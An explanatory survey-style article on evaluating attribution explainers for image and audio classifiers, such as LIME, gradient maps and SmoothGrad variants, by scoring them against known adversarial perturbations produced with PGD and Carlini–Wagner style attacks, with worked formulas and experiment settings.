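# Testing explanations of audio and image classifiers with adversarial examples

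## What would it mean for an explanation of a classifier to be right?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" for a photograph or "someone is singing" for a stretch of music. The most accurate classifiers for pictures and sounds are deep neural networks, which compute an answer from millions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading those weights. Researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that take one decision of a trained classifier and assign an importance to each part of the input. But the true reasons are unknown, so it is hard to tell a good explainer from a bad one. One way to test an explainer is to alter an input until the classifier errs, then check whether the explainer marks the alteration. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer did this with images in 2019. A group at Johannes Kepler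 University Linz applied the idea to audio in 2021 and tested both image and audio classifiers in 2022.

### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue, and outputs a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) uses five networks trained on ImageNet. Their answers were correct for between 57% and 77% of the validation images, depending on the network.

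Before a classifier receives a recording, software usually cuts it into short overlapping frames and measures how much energy each frame has in each frequency band. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as the value. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, used a singing-voice detector that works this way. Its spectrograms have 80 frequency bands on the Mel scale, which spaces the bands roughly as people hear pitch, and a new frame starts about every 14 milliseconds. Each input is 115 frames long, so the network receives 9,200 numbers for about 1.6 seconds of music. It outputs a single number, and the answer is "sing" if that number is above 0.51 and "no sing" otherwise.

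Researchers can run image explainers on spectrograms with little change, because a spectrogram is laid out like an image. But both axes of a photograph represent space, while a spectrogram's horizontal axis represents time and its vertical axis represents frequency.

An explainer outputs an attribution map, which has one importance value for each pixel, spectrogram cell or segment. A segment is a group of neighbouring pixels or cells that the explainer treats as one feature. Praher and colleagues, for example, cut their spectrograms into 20 rectangles, each 20 bands high and about a third of a second wide, so each of their maps consists of 20 numbers. A higher value means a larger effect on the prediction. If the map of a cat photo is bright at the ears and dark at the sofa, it implies that the ears raised this network's score for "tabby cat" more than the sofa did. That can be false even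 though ears are a good way to recognise a cat, because the map is a claim about the classifier, not the scene.

People act on explanations of classifiers. *Deepfake Media Forensics* describes maps on spectrograms that show forensic experts which frequency bands and moments a detector uses to tell a faked voice from a real one. If a map is wrong, an expert who repeats what it shows in an investigation gives a false account of why the detector flagged the recording.

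### Convincing and correct

An attribution map is plausible if it convinces the person who looks at it, and faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, define the words this way for image classifiers, following a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020 for language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's point that faithfulness comes in degrees, so a test should grade how faithful a map is.

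Hoedt and colleagues use "plausibility" in their title to mean how well an explanation matches the parts of the input that strongly influence the classification. Nearly everyone else would call this faithfulness.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) discusses how a heatmap for a breast scan can look right to a doctor without being faithful to the network. The map may mark the lesion, as a doctor would hope, even though changing the marked region barely affects the prediction. A map may also be faithful but clinically useless, because the network relies on a confounder, such as an imaging artefact, and the map marks it. In the paper's own experiment, most of the explainers that target a particular class marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores on faithfulness tests differed widely.

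*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two explainers on a sign language network. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from an internal layer of the network, marked the whole hand and a little beyond it. Its variant Grad-CAM++ marked a tight region around the fingers. Restricting the input to the Grad-CAM++ region lowered the network's confidence by 97.40% on average, and the paper concludes that the sharper maps were less faithful. The figure probably overstates the gap, because a wider map leaves more of the picture in place, which helps Grad-CAM, and an image with everything but a few fingers masked is unlike anything in the training data. Even so, the result doesn't support trusting a map because it looks tidier.

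Plausibility and faithfulness can also go together. Cohen and colleagues ran a user study in which people's preferences agreed much better with the ranking from their new faithfulness score than with the rankings from older scores. I think this is weak evidence for the score, because faithfulness is supposed to be independent of what people prefer.

### Why the maps are hard to check

To judge whether an explanation is right, we would have to know which parts of the input drove the output, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the explainer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that researchers can only measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

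One proxy for correctness is agreement with human annotation. Someone draws a box around the dog in an image, and the evaluator checks whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explainers, object that such scores confuse matching the annotation with being right about the network. For example, a map that fits the box perfectly is wrong if the network recognised the dog by the lawn.

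Often there is no box, and the evaluator judges the map by eye. People tend to accept a map when it marks the parts they would have used themselves, which is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of counting whatever matches one's expectations as evidence. Audio is poorly suited to this kind of evaluation. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) finds that studies of audio explainers still rely mostly on visual inspection of maps over spectrograms, but few people have firm expectations about what a spectrogram of a singing voice should look like, let alone which of its cells matter.

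*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence rather than judging their content. When the model was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether an explanation is right.

### When explainers disagree

Explainers contradict each other, so comparing them does not make up for the lack of a known correct explanation. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the practitioners they interviewed encountered it in their daily work.

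Explainers can still disagree about the same classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares explainers on one network, ResNet-18, used to detect malaria parasites in blood smears. Grad-CAM concentrated its marks near the centre of the image, where the parasite was. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two other common explainers, scattered theirs across the whole image. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the limits of explainers much less for speech than for vision and language.

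The same explainer can also give conflicting explanations when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that finds floods in radar images. They used the kind of explainer that hides a patch of the input and records how much the output changes. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five kinds of filler for the hidden part. Some combinations produced contradictory maps for the same prediction.

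What follows from all this is in dispute. Hoedt and colleagues infer that at least some explainers fail to capture the real workings of the system, and that one explainer's map cannot serve as the answer key for another's. Sarpong and Commey think that the question of which map is correct is usually ill-posed, because different explainers answer different questions. Their survey has a small example that makes the point well. Take a "classifier" with a single input feature and the output

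f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x),

and ask how important the feature is at x = 1. The slope of the curve there is about 0.034, so an explainer that measures the effect of a tiny change reports a feature that hardly matters. But the output at x = 1 is about 0.993 higher than at x = 0, so an explainer that compares the feature's presence with its absence gives it nearly all the credit. Both numbers are correct. The mistake lies in presenting either of them as "the importance" without the question that it answers.

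Disagreement between explainers does not by itself show that any of them is wrong, and agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. *Explainable detection of machine generated music and early systematic evaluation* found single explainers so variable on spectrograms that it kept only the regions where several of them overlapped, which it describes as a filter against noise from any one method. The overlap may well filter out that noise, but explainers can share an error, particularly when they use similar calculations. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), two explainers that both multiply gradients by input values produced rankings with a correlation of at least 0.96, while the plain gradient correlated with one of them at −0.35 in one configuration. The paper treats the high correlation as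 consistency between related methods, not as proof that either is faithful.

### The usual checks and their known weaknesses

Researchers have three common ways to test a map without an answer key.

The most popular test is deletion. The evaluator removes pixels in the order that the saliency map ranks them, starting with the highest, and measures the classifier's confidence. The faster the confidence drops, the more faithful the map is judged to be. The objection is that the classifier wasn't trained on pictures with holes in them, so its confidence may drop because of the holes rather than because the removed pixels were important. Cohen and colleagues blanked or blurred pixels at random, leaving most of the content visible, and still found images whose predicted class changed.

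Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the result of a deletion test depends on the filler. They summarised each test as the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With black filler, a random ordering of the patches scored 0.355 and the six explainers scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test hardly distinguished the explainers from chance. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, the random ordering scored 0.512 and the explainers between 0.336 and 0.417. They also found that which explainer comes first depends on the filler, but the gaps were tiny and the confidence intervals overlapped. Their network also classified only 57% of the test cases correctly. Choosing a filler is further complicated in audio. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points out that a widely used training recipe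 replaces strips of the spectrogram with zeros, so a network trained with it has already been exposed to zeros as filler.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy. The evaluator removes the highly ranked pixels from the images, trains a new model on what remains so that missing pixels are familiar to it, and checks whether its accuracy falls more than after random removal. Several explainers scored close to random. The test takes a lot of computation, since every point on the curve requires a full training run. It also measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one whose decision was to be explained.

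Adebayo and colleagues tested explainers by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers. If an explainer's map stays the same after this, it can't depend on what the model learned. Guided Backpropagation, an explainer known for its crisp pictures, failed the test. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. A map can change completely when the weights change even if it marked the wrong pixels for the original model.

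### Causing the error on purpose

All three checks start from a decision whose cause is unknown. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer but a person would not, which lets a test start from the cause. *Artificial intelligence explainability* credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering such examples. Most research since then has been on images, but audio classifiers have the same weakness. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues recently caused errors in state-of-the-art audio classifiers with changes that resemble the effect of a different recording device.

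Praher and colleagues use this weakness to test explanations. They take 1.6 seconds of music that the detector classifies as "sing" and change the classification to "no sing" by adding a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the spectrogram that a listener would not notice. The two inputs are otherwise identical, so the perturbation must account for the new classification, and the researchers know exactly which cells of the spectrogram it changed. They then use an explainer to find which parts of the altered excerpt led to "no sing", and compare the parts it marks with the parts that changed.

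Scoring an explanation against the known location of an adversarial perturbation removes the need for a human judge. People have no intuition about where an inaudible change should be, so an explanation can't score well just by looking sensible, and Hoedt and colleagues recommend the method largely for that reason. It also needs no second network. However, the known location is the right answer only if the explainer should have marked all the perturbed parts, and a perturbation can spread over the entire spectrogram even when a fraction of it would have been enough to change the classifier's output.

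## How do the tested methods decide which parts of an input matter?

Hoedt and colleagues tested thirteen explainers on images and one of them, LIME, on sound as well. LIME hides parts of an input and records how the classifier's output changes. The other twelve compute gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier, while a gradient explainer needs access to the network's weights.

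### LIME on three segments

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A deep network is too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a simple formula may approximate it well enough for inputs close to the one being explained.

Suppose a singing-voice detector outputs 0.90 for an excerpt. LIME cuts the spectrogram into segments, here just A, B and C. It makes copies of the excerpt with some segments hidden under a filler, such as grey in an image. Each copy has a list z' with a 1 for every visible segment and a 0 for every hidden one, so (0, 1, 1) is the copy with only A hidden. LIME runs the detector on each copy and records the output f(z). Three segments allow eight combinations. The detector outputs below are invented, but the weights follow from the settings that Praher and colleagues use.

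| Hidden segments | Detector's output | Weight in the fit | Output of LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| all | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The weight makes copies close to the original count for more. It is

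π = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that D compares the images themselves. Praher and colleagues checked the source code and found that it compares the lists of ones and zeros. With the cosine distance that they use, D depends only on how many segments are hidden, so hiding a nearly silent segment moves a copy exactly as far from the original as hiding the loudest one. The neighbourhood is also wide. With 20 segments and σ = 0.25, a copy with half its segments hidden still has a weight of about 0.25.

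LIME then finds the linear formula

g(z') = b + w·z'

with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π (f(z) − g(z'))². For the table it is

g(z') = 0.26 + 0.52·A + 0.12·B + 0.00·C,

where each letter stands for 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficients are the explanation: A mattered most for "sing", B a little, and C not at all. A negative coefficient would mean that a segment counted against "sing".

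But the formula has only one number for B, and in this example hiding B lowers the detector's score by 0.10 when A is visible and by 0.30 when A is hidden. LIME gives B 0.12 because it weights copies with one hidden segment about ten times as heavily as copies with two. If all eight copies counted equally, A would get 0.60 and B 0.20, the same values SHAP would give here. Sarpong and Commey explain that KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, is a LIME-style fit with different weights. So some of the importance LIME reports for a segment comes from the weighting rather than the detector.

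To measure how well the formula imitates the classifier, Praher and colleagues use the fidelity score, which is the R² of the linear fit:

R² = 1 − (squared error of g) / (squared error of the best constant).

A score of 1 means that the formula reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. Praher and colleagues find the values in between hard to interpret. In the example, the score is 0.99 when computed with the same weights as the fit. Yet when A and B are both hidden, the formula predicts 0.26 and the detector outputs 0.10. This error barely lowers the score because that copy has so little weight. The score also measures the fit on inputs with hidden segments, so a high value doesn't show that the detector treats those inputs as it treats ordinary music.

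Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. A linear formula can't explain a classifier that is strongly non-linear even close to the input. Showing and hiding segments of an image also can't explain a decision based on a property of the whole image, such as the sepia tone that makes a classifier label a photograph "retro".

### How many samples are enough?

Real explanations use more than three segments, and each additional segment doubles the number of combinations. Praher and colleagues use 20 rectangles, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, and sample 8,192 of them at random. Hoedt and colleagues use only 512 samples per image to save computing time. Because the samples are random, a second run on the same input can give a different explanation.

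Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, measured the stability of explanations for a singing-voice detector. They cut each excerpt into ten slices of time, ran the explainer five times and counted how many different slices appeared among the top three. A perfectly stable explainer would score three. With at least 50,000 samples, the median was four. Ten slices have only 1,024 combinations, so running the classifier once on each would have taken less computation and removed the randomness.

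### Cutting up pictures and sounds

LIME cannot distinguish between parts of the same segment, so the choice of segments limits what it can show. For images, Hoedt and colleagues use either the squares of a 4 × 4 grid or superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar-looking neighbouring pixels computed with an algorithm called SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). A superpixel tends to follow the outline of an ear or a sofa cushion, which a square would cut through. They set SLIC to produce 16 segments per image, but it produced about 11 on average, so the top three segments cover a larger share of the picture with superpixels than with squares.

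SoundLIME applies LIME to sound. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) divided a recording into time segments, frequency bands, or rectangles covering a range of both. For a neural singing-voice detector, they used 24 rectangles, six along the time axis and four along the frequency axis. Each is about a quarter of a second long so that a person can turn it back into sound and listen to it.

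Mishra, Sturm and Dixon also used SoundLIME to explain a much simpler singing detector, a decision tree that was right 71.4% of the time. In one excerpt, someone sings only during the first 0.4 seconds. The tree gave a probability of 0.80 for singing, but two of the three slices SoundLIME ranked highest came after the singing had stopped. The researchers concluded that the tree was untrustworthy. They may be right, but the example doesn't show whether the tree or the explanation was at fault.

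### What replaces a hidden segment

A classifier needs an input of fixed size, so LIME has to replace a segment with other values, such as zeros, rather than remove it. In a spectrogram, zero stands for an average amount of energy, not silence, because software normally takes the logarithm of the energies and shifts each frequency band so that its average over the training data is zero. Writing zeros into a quiet passage therefore makes it louder.

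Mishra, Benetos and colleagues compared five fillers: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and random noise. For seven of eight excerpts, not one segment was in the top three under all five. (Explanations with the dataset minimum also varied from run to run, which accounts for some of the disagreement.)

To choose among the fillers, they built excerpts with three slices of singing and seven of instruments, and kept the 656 that the detector classified as singing. Then they checked how often SoundLIME's top three were the three sung slices:

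| Filler | All three found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |

Guessing would find all three in fewer than 1% of excerpts, so even the worst filler does better than chance. But the comparison depends on the detector responding to the sung slices. If it partly relied on something else, the filler with the best match would not be the one with the most faithful explanations. The excerpts were also unlike the training data, since the sung slices had no accompaniment. Praher and colleagues tried zero, minimum and mean fillers in their own experiments, found similar results, and report those for the mean.

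### Instruments as segments

Dividing a spectrogram into rectangles works less well than dividing a picture into patches. In a photograph, a dog hides the part of a sofa behind it, so each pixel belongs to one object. In a recording, voice and drums sound at the same time, and their energies mix in the same cells of the spectrogram. A sung note also has a fundamental and overtones that appear as separate stripes at different frequencies, often in different rectangles.

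*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) therefore replaces the rectangles with instruments. Its method, audioLIME, first splits the recording into sources such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. To "hide" the drums, it mixes the other sources without them. The result is still music, so the method needs no filler, and a listener can play the explanation. Four to six sources give at most 64 combinations, so audioLIME tries them all instead of sampling at random. *audioLIME* (2020) applies the method to two music taggers, programs that attach labels to songs.

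The explanation can only be as accurate as the separation, though. If some of the voice leaks into the piano track, some of the voice's importance is attributed to the piano. An adversarial perturbation doesn't belong to any instrument, and a separator would probably spread it over several tracks. Rectangles are more practical for a test with perturbations, because Praher and colleagues can divide the perturbation into the same rectangles as the spectrogram.

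### The slope at every pixel

The simplest gradient explainer, Saliency, takes the score S_c for a class c and computes its slope with respect to every pixel:

A = ∂S_c/∂x.

If a pixel's slope is 3, raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A large positive or negative slope marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so Saliency needs only a tiny fraction of the computation that LIME does.

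It can miss an important feature when the output has levelled off, because the slope is then near zero, as in the one-feature example from the previous section.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the slopes travel backwards. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In the ordinary calculation a slope R gets past a ReLU if the unit was active, meaning that its input was positive. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition:

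R passes if the unit was active and R > 0; otherwise it becomes 0.

Guided backpropagation removes the negative slopes at every layer, which makes the maps much sharper. But the maps no longer contain slopes of the network's output, and it's hard to say exactly what their values measure. Sarpong and Commey add that two networks that compute the same function can get different maps. The maps also barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

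Integrated Gradients deals with the flat slopes by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline x', an input that stands for the absence of everything, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. For each pixel i it averages the slopes along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i between x' and x.

In the one-feature example with 0 as the baseline, this gives 0.993. The values for all pixels always add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. When the output is the product of two features, f = x₁·x₂, and both equal 1, saliency gives each a slope of 1. Hiding either feature by setting it to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. Integrated Gradients gives each 0.5, and the two values add up to the output of 1.

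The importance assigned to each pixel depends on the baseline. Hoedt and colleagues use a black image, which is a common choice. A pixel that is black in the photograph then has x_i − x'_i = 0 and gets no importance, even if the classifier relies on its being black. The map for an adversarial example also accounts for the difference between the altered photograph and a black image, not between the altered photograph and the clean one. Sarpong and Commey list alternative baselines, such as the average training image or an average over many baselines, and each assigns importance differently.

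### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps often look like static, because the slopes can change abruptly from one pixel to the next. Three variants try to smooth them. Each adds random noise to the image several times, 25 times in the tests by Hoedt and colleagues, and computes a map for every noisy copy. If g stands for the value of one pixel in these maps, then

- SmoothGrad = average of g
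- SmoothGrad-Squared = average of g²
- VarGrad = variance of g.

Suppose there are only two noisy copies of the input. A pixel with slopes of +3 and −3 gets 0 from SmoothGrad, because they cancel, and 9 from both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. A pixel with a slope of 2 in both copies gets 2 from SmoothGrad, 4 from SmoothGrad-Squared and 0 from VarGrad. VarGrad ignores a pixel whose influence is strong but constant, which is surprising for a measure of importance.

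SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Where the slopes mostly cancel, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give almost the same map, so their agreement there isn't independent confirmation. Applying these three variants to Saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients gives nine explainers. LIME and the three unsmoothed methods bring the total to thirteen.

### From pixels to segments

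LIME assigns an image at most 16 importance scores, while a gradient explainer assigns tens of thousands. This difference complicated Mishra, Sturm and Dixon's comparison of SoundLIME with gradient maps on 1,349 excerpts. They kept the spectrogram cells with the largest positive gradients and counted how many lay inside SoundLIME's top three rectangles. On average, 46.5% did, though the share ranged from below 10% to 100% across excerpts. Three of the 24 rectangles cover an eighth of the spectrogram, so the two methods agree far more than chance would predict. But the result depends on the cut-off for a "large" gradient and the number of rectangles, both of which they had to choose.

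In 2019, Göpfert and colleagues instead gave every pixel the weight of its LIME segment, took the same number of top pixels from each explainer, and measured their overlap with the attacked region. Hoedt and colleagues object that this favours LIME, because its top pixels always come in solid blocks. A gradient map can be strongest in the attacked region and still have many of its top pixels elsewhere.

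Their solution is to average the pixel values within each segment, so that every explainer ends up with one number per segment. They compare three ways of doing it: averaging the raw values, the absolute values, or only the positive values. The choice can decide which segment wins, as in this made-up example with four pixels per segment:

| Pixel values | Raw | Absolute | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
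| +4, −4, +2, −2 | 0 | 3 | **3** |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| −5, −5, −5, +1 | −3.5 | **4** | 1 |

Hoedt and colleagues report the absolute version because it gave the highest label-flip rates in preliminary experiments. The label-flip rate is the share of inputs whose classification changes when only the perturbation in the explainer's chosen segments is added to the clean input. They also judge the explainers by this rate, so they picked the averaging rule under which the gradient explainers scored best. If those explainers still do badly, a poor choice among these three rules isn't the reason, but a high score is less impressive than it would be with a rule fixed in advance.

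Taking absolute values also means that the averaged map shows where the classifier is sensitive, not which parts support its answer. The third segment in the example ranks highest even though brightening most of its pixels would lower the class score. Measuring sensitivity probably helps in this test, since an attack can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it and can exploit a steep slope in either direction. But the map would not suit a user who wants to know what counted in favour of "tabby cat".

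### What each method measures

| Explainer | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| LIME, SoundLIME, audioLIME | How much does the output change when this part is hidden, averaged over copies with other parts hidden too? |
| Saliency | How fast does the score change if this pixel changes slightly? |
| Guided Backpropagation | No exact question; a filtered version of Saliency's |
| Integrated Gradients | How much of the difference between the baseline's score and this input's is due to this pixel? |
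| SmoothGrad | How fast does the score change with this pixel, on average over noisy copies? |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | How strong is that effect, whatever its direction? |
| VarGrad | How much does that effect vary from one noisy copy to the next? |

The smoothed explainers appear here in their plain form, applied to Saliency. An adversarial perturbation changes many pixels slightly, which is closer to what Saliency measures, the effect of small pixel changes, than to what LIME measures, the effect of hiding whole regions.

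These older methods are still in use. In three papers from 2026, the malaria study used Integrated Gradients, Schlegel and Hänsch hid patches in their flood study, and Sarpong and Commey's survey covered LIME, the gradient methods and a growing family of Grad-CAM variants. The survey also describes two other methods as standard for transformers, a more recent network design. One multiplies the network's attention weights across its layers, and the other passes the class score backwards through the layers. None of the three adversarial tests includes either method.

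*Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music* (2024) uses SoundLIME with 150 samples per explanation, far fewer than Mishra and colleagues needed for stable results on their detector. *MusicLIME* (2024) extends audioLIME to classifiers that receive both a recording and its lyrics. It cuts the recording into ten time segments, splits each into vocals, drums, bass and everything else, then fits one linear model to the sounds and words together. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) continues research on hiding parts of a spectrogram, so what should replace a hidden segment is still an open question.

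## How does an adversarial input supply a known cause, and how is an explanation scored against it?

Suppose that a singing-voice detector gives an excerpt a score of 0.40. The threshold is 0.51, so the answer is "no sing". Someone now changes the spectrogram slightly, the score rises to 0.54, and the answer becomes "sing". Cut the spectrogram into four equal segments, and suppose that the change in each one has this effect on the score:

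| Segment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the change | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

The numbers are invented, and the effects in a real network don't add up this neatly. An explainer receives the altered excerpt and marks A and C as the reasons for "sing". To score that explanation, an evaluator needs a way to produce the change, a rule for which parts of it count as the cause, and a measure of how closely A and C match those parts.

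### Following the slope

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single input is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L(f(x), t) = −log p(t | x).

An attack changes the input and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class as t and tries to lower the loss for that class. In the example, t is "sing", and the loss falls from −log 0.40 = 0.92 to −log 0.54 = 0.62.

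The backward pass that Saliency uses for class scores also gives the slope g_i of the loss for every input value. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ g_i·δ_i.

If no value may change by more than ε, the right-hand side is lowest when every value moves by the full ε against its slope:

δ_i = −ε·sign(g_i).

This lowers the loss by about ε·Σ|g_i|. Even tiny slopes can add up to a meaningful change, because there are so many of them. Segment A has 2,300 cells, a quarter of the detector's 9,200. If each cell moves by 0.1 in the right direction, an average slope of 0.00035 is enough to raise the score by 0.08.

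Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this one-step attack as the fast gradient sign method. Their version is untargeted, so it raises the loss of the true class without aiming for a particular wrong class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even the smallest ε they tried halved the accuracy of Inception v3, an image network. Raising ε reduced accuracy only slightly further at first, and very large values made the images unrecognizable to people too. The straight-line approximation holds only near the starting point, so it can be inaccurate over one large step.

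### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the slopes after each one. They called this the basic iterative method. With a target class, the update is

x_(n+1) = clip_ε( x_n − η·sign(∇L(f(x_n), t)) ).

Here η is the step size and ε is the clipping bound. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its clean value, clipping brings it back to that limit. A larger ε makes the attack more likely to succeed but the change easier to see. η has to be well below ε, or the method becomes the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on a scale from 0 to 255.

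Their target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. With 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, also allows a random target class, which Hoedt and colleagues use.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more general form. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker defines a set of permitted changes, and after each step the method projects the result back onto that set by moving it to the nearest permitted point. If no pixel may differ by more than ε, the projection clips each pixel's change to that limit. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, therefore treats this version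 of PGD as equivalent to the basic iterative method.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on several images from two small datasets, starting from 100,000 random points around each image. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, but the perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. So an image has many different perturbations that work about equally well, and a test of an explainer uses just one. The location of the change depends on that particular attack and doesn't show where the image is weakest.

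Hoedt and colleagues started PGD from the clean image and allowed up to 100 steps. They searched for the settings that made the most attacks succeed with the smallest changes to the images. Their published code runs this search on 1,000 validation images. With the chosen settings, the attack succeeded on more than 99.6% of the 50,000 images for each of their five networks.

### A penalty on size for sound

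PGD limits the change to each pixel but doesn't otherwise try to keep the perturbation small. For sound, Hoedt and colleagues use a different attack because earlier experiments found its changes harder to hear. It is based on the attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which Carlini and Wagner (2018) used to make a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose.

They wanted the quietest change that produced the target phrase. Gradient descent handles such a condition badly, since the output either is the phrase or isn't. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a loss and minimised

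‖δ‖² + c·L(f(x + δ), t),

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of all squared changes. They also set a ceiling on the loudness of δ, lowered it whenever they succeeded, and continued until they found no further solution.

*End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) adapted the attack to a network that recognises instruments and singing. It replaced the speech loss with cross-entropy and stopped at the first success instead of continuing to lower the limit on the perturbation's size. Stopping there tends to leave the output only just past the decision boundary, so removing even a small part of the perturbation may undo the error.

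Praher and colleagues use the same kind of objective against the singing-voice detector:

L_total = ‖δ‖² + α·L(f(x + δ), t),

δ_(n+1) = clip_ε( δ_n − η·sign(∇L_total) ).

The weight factor α sets the exchange rate between a small change and a wrong answer. To see its effect, take the slope of L_total for a single cell, which is

2δ_i + α·g_i.

At the start δ_i is 0, so the penalty has no effect and the first step is the same as in PGD. As the cell moves away from its clean value, the penalty pulls it back harder. The cell moves only while α·|g_i| is greater than 2|δ_i|, so it stops at about α·|g_i|/2 unless it reaches the clipping bound first. In the example, a slope of 0.00035 in the score corresponds to a slope of about 0.0009 in the loss. With α = 15, this cell would stop at about 0.007, far below the 0.1 assumed above. The attack therefore has to rely on cells with steeper slopes, whereas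 PGD moves steep and flat cells by the same amount per step. This difference affects how well the size of a change predicts its effect.

The settings in the Linz experiments were:

| Attack | Bound ε | Step size η | Weight α | Most steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on AlexNet | 0.10 | 0.01 | none | 100 |
| PGD on the other four image networks | 0.05 | 0.01 | none | 100 |
| Audio attack on the spectrogram | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 15 | 1,000 |
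| Audio attack on the waveform | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 2 | 1,000 |

In most of the image networks, a pixel can reach its bound in five steps, while a spectrogram cell needs 200. The bounds cannot be compared across rows because their units differ. Each frequency band of the spectrogram has a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, so 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Attacking the waveform or the spectrogram

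A waveform is a list of sound-pressure values, 22,050 per second for the singing-voice detector. An attacker can change these values or the spectrogram that the software computes from them.

Changing the spectrogram is simpler because it is the network's input, but the changed spectrogram may not correspond to any possible sound. Each frame covers 1,024 samples and a new frame starts every 315, so every sample contributes to three or four frames. Neighbouring columns of a real spectrogram therefore depend on each other, and an attack that changes cells one by one can break that dependence.

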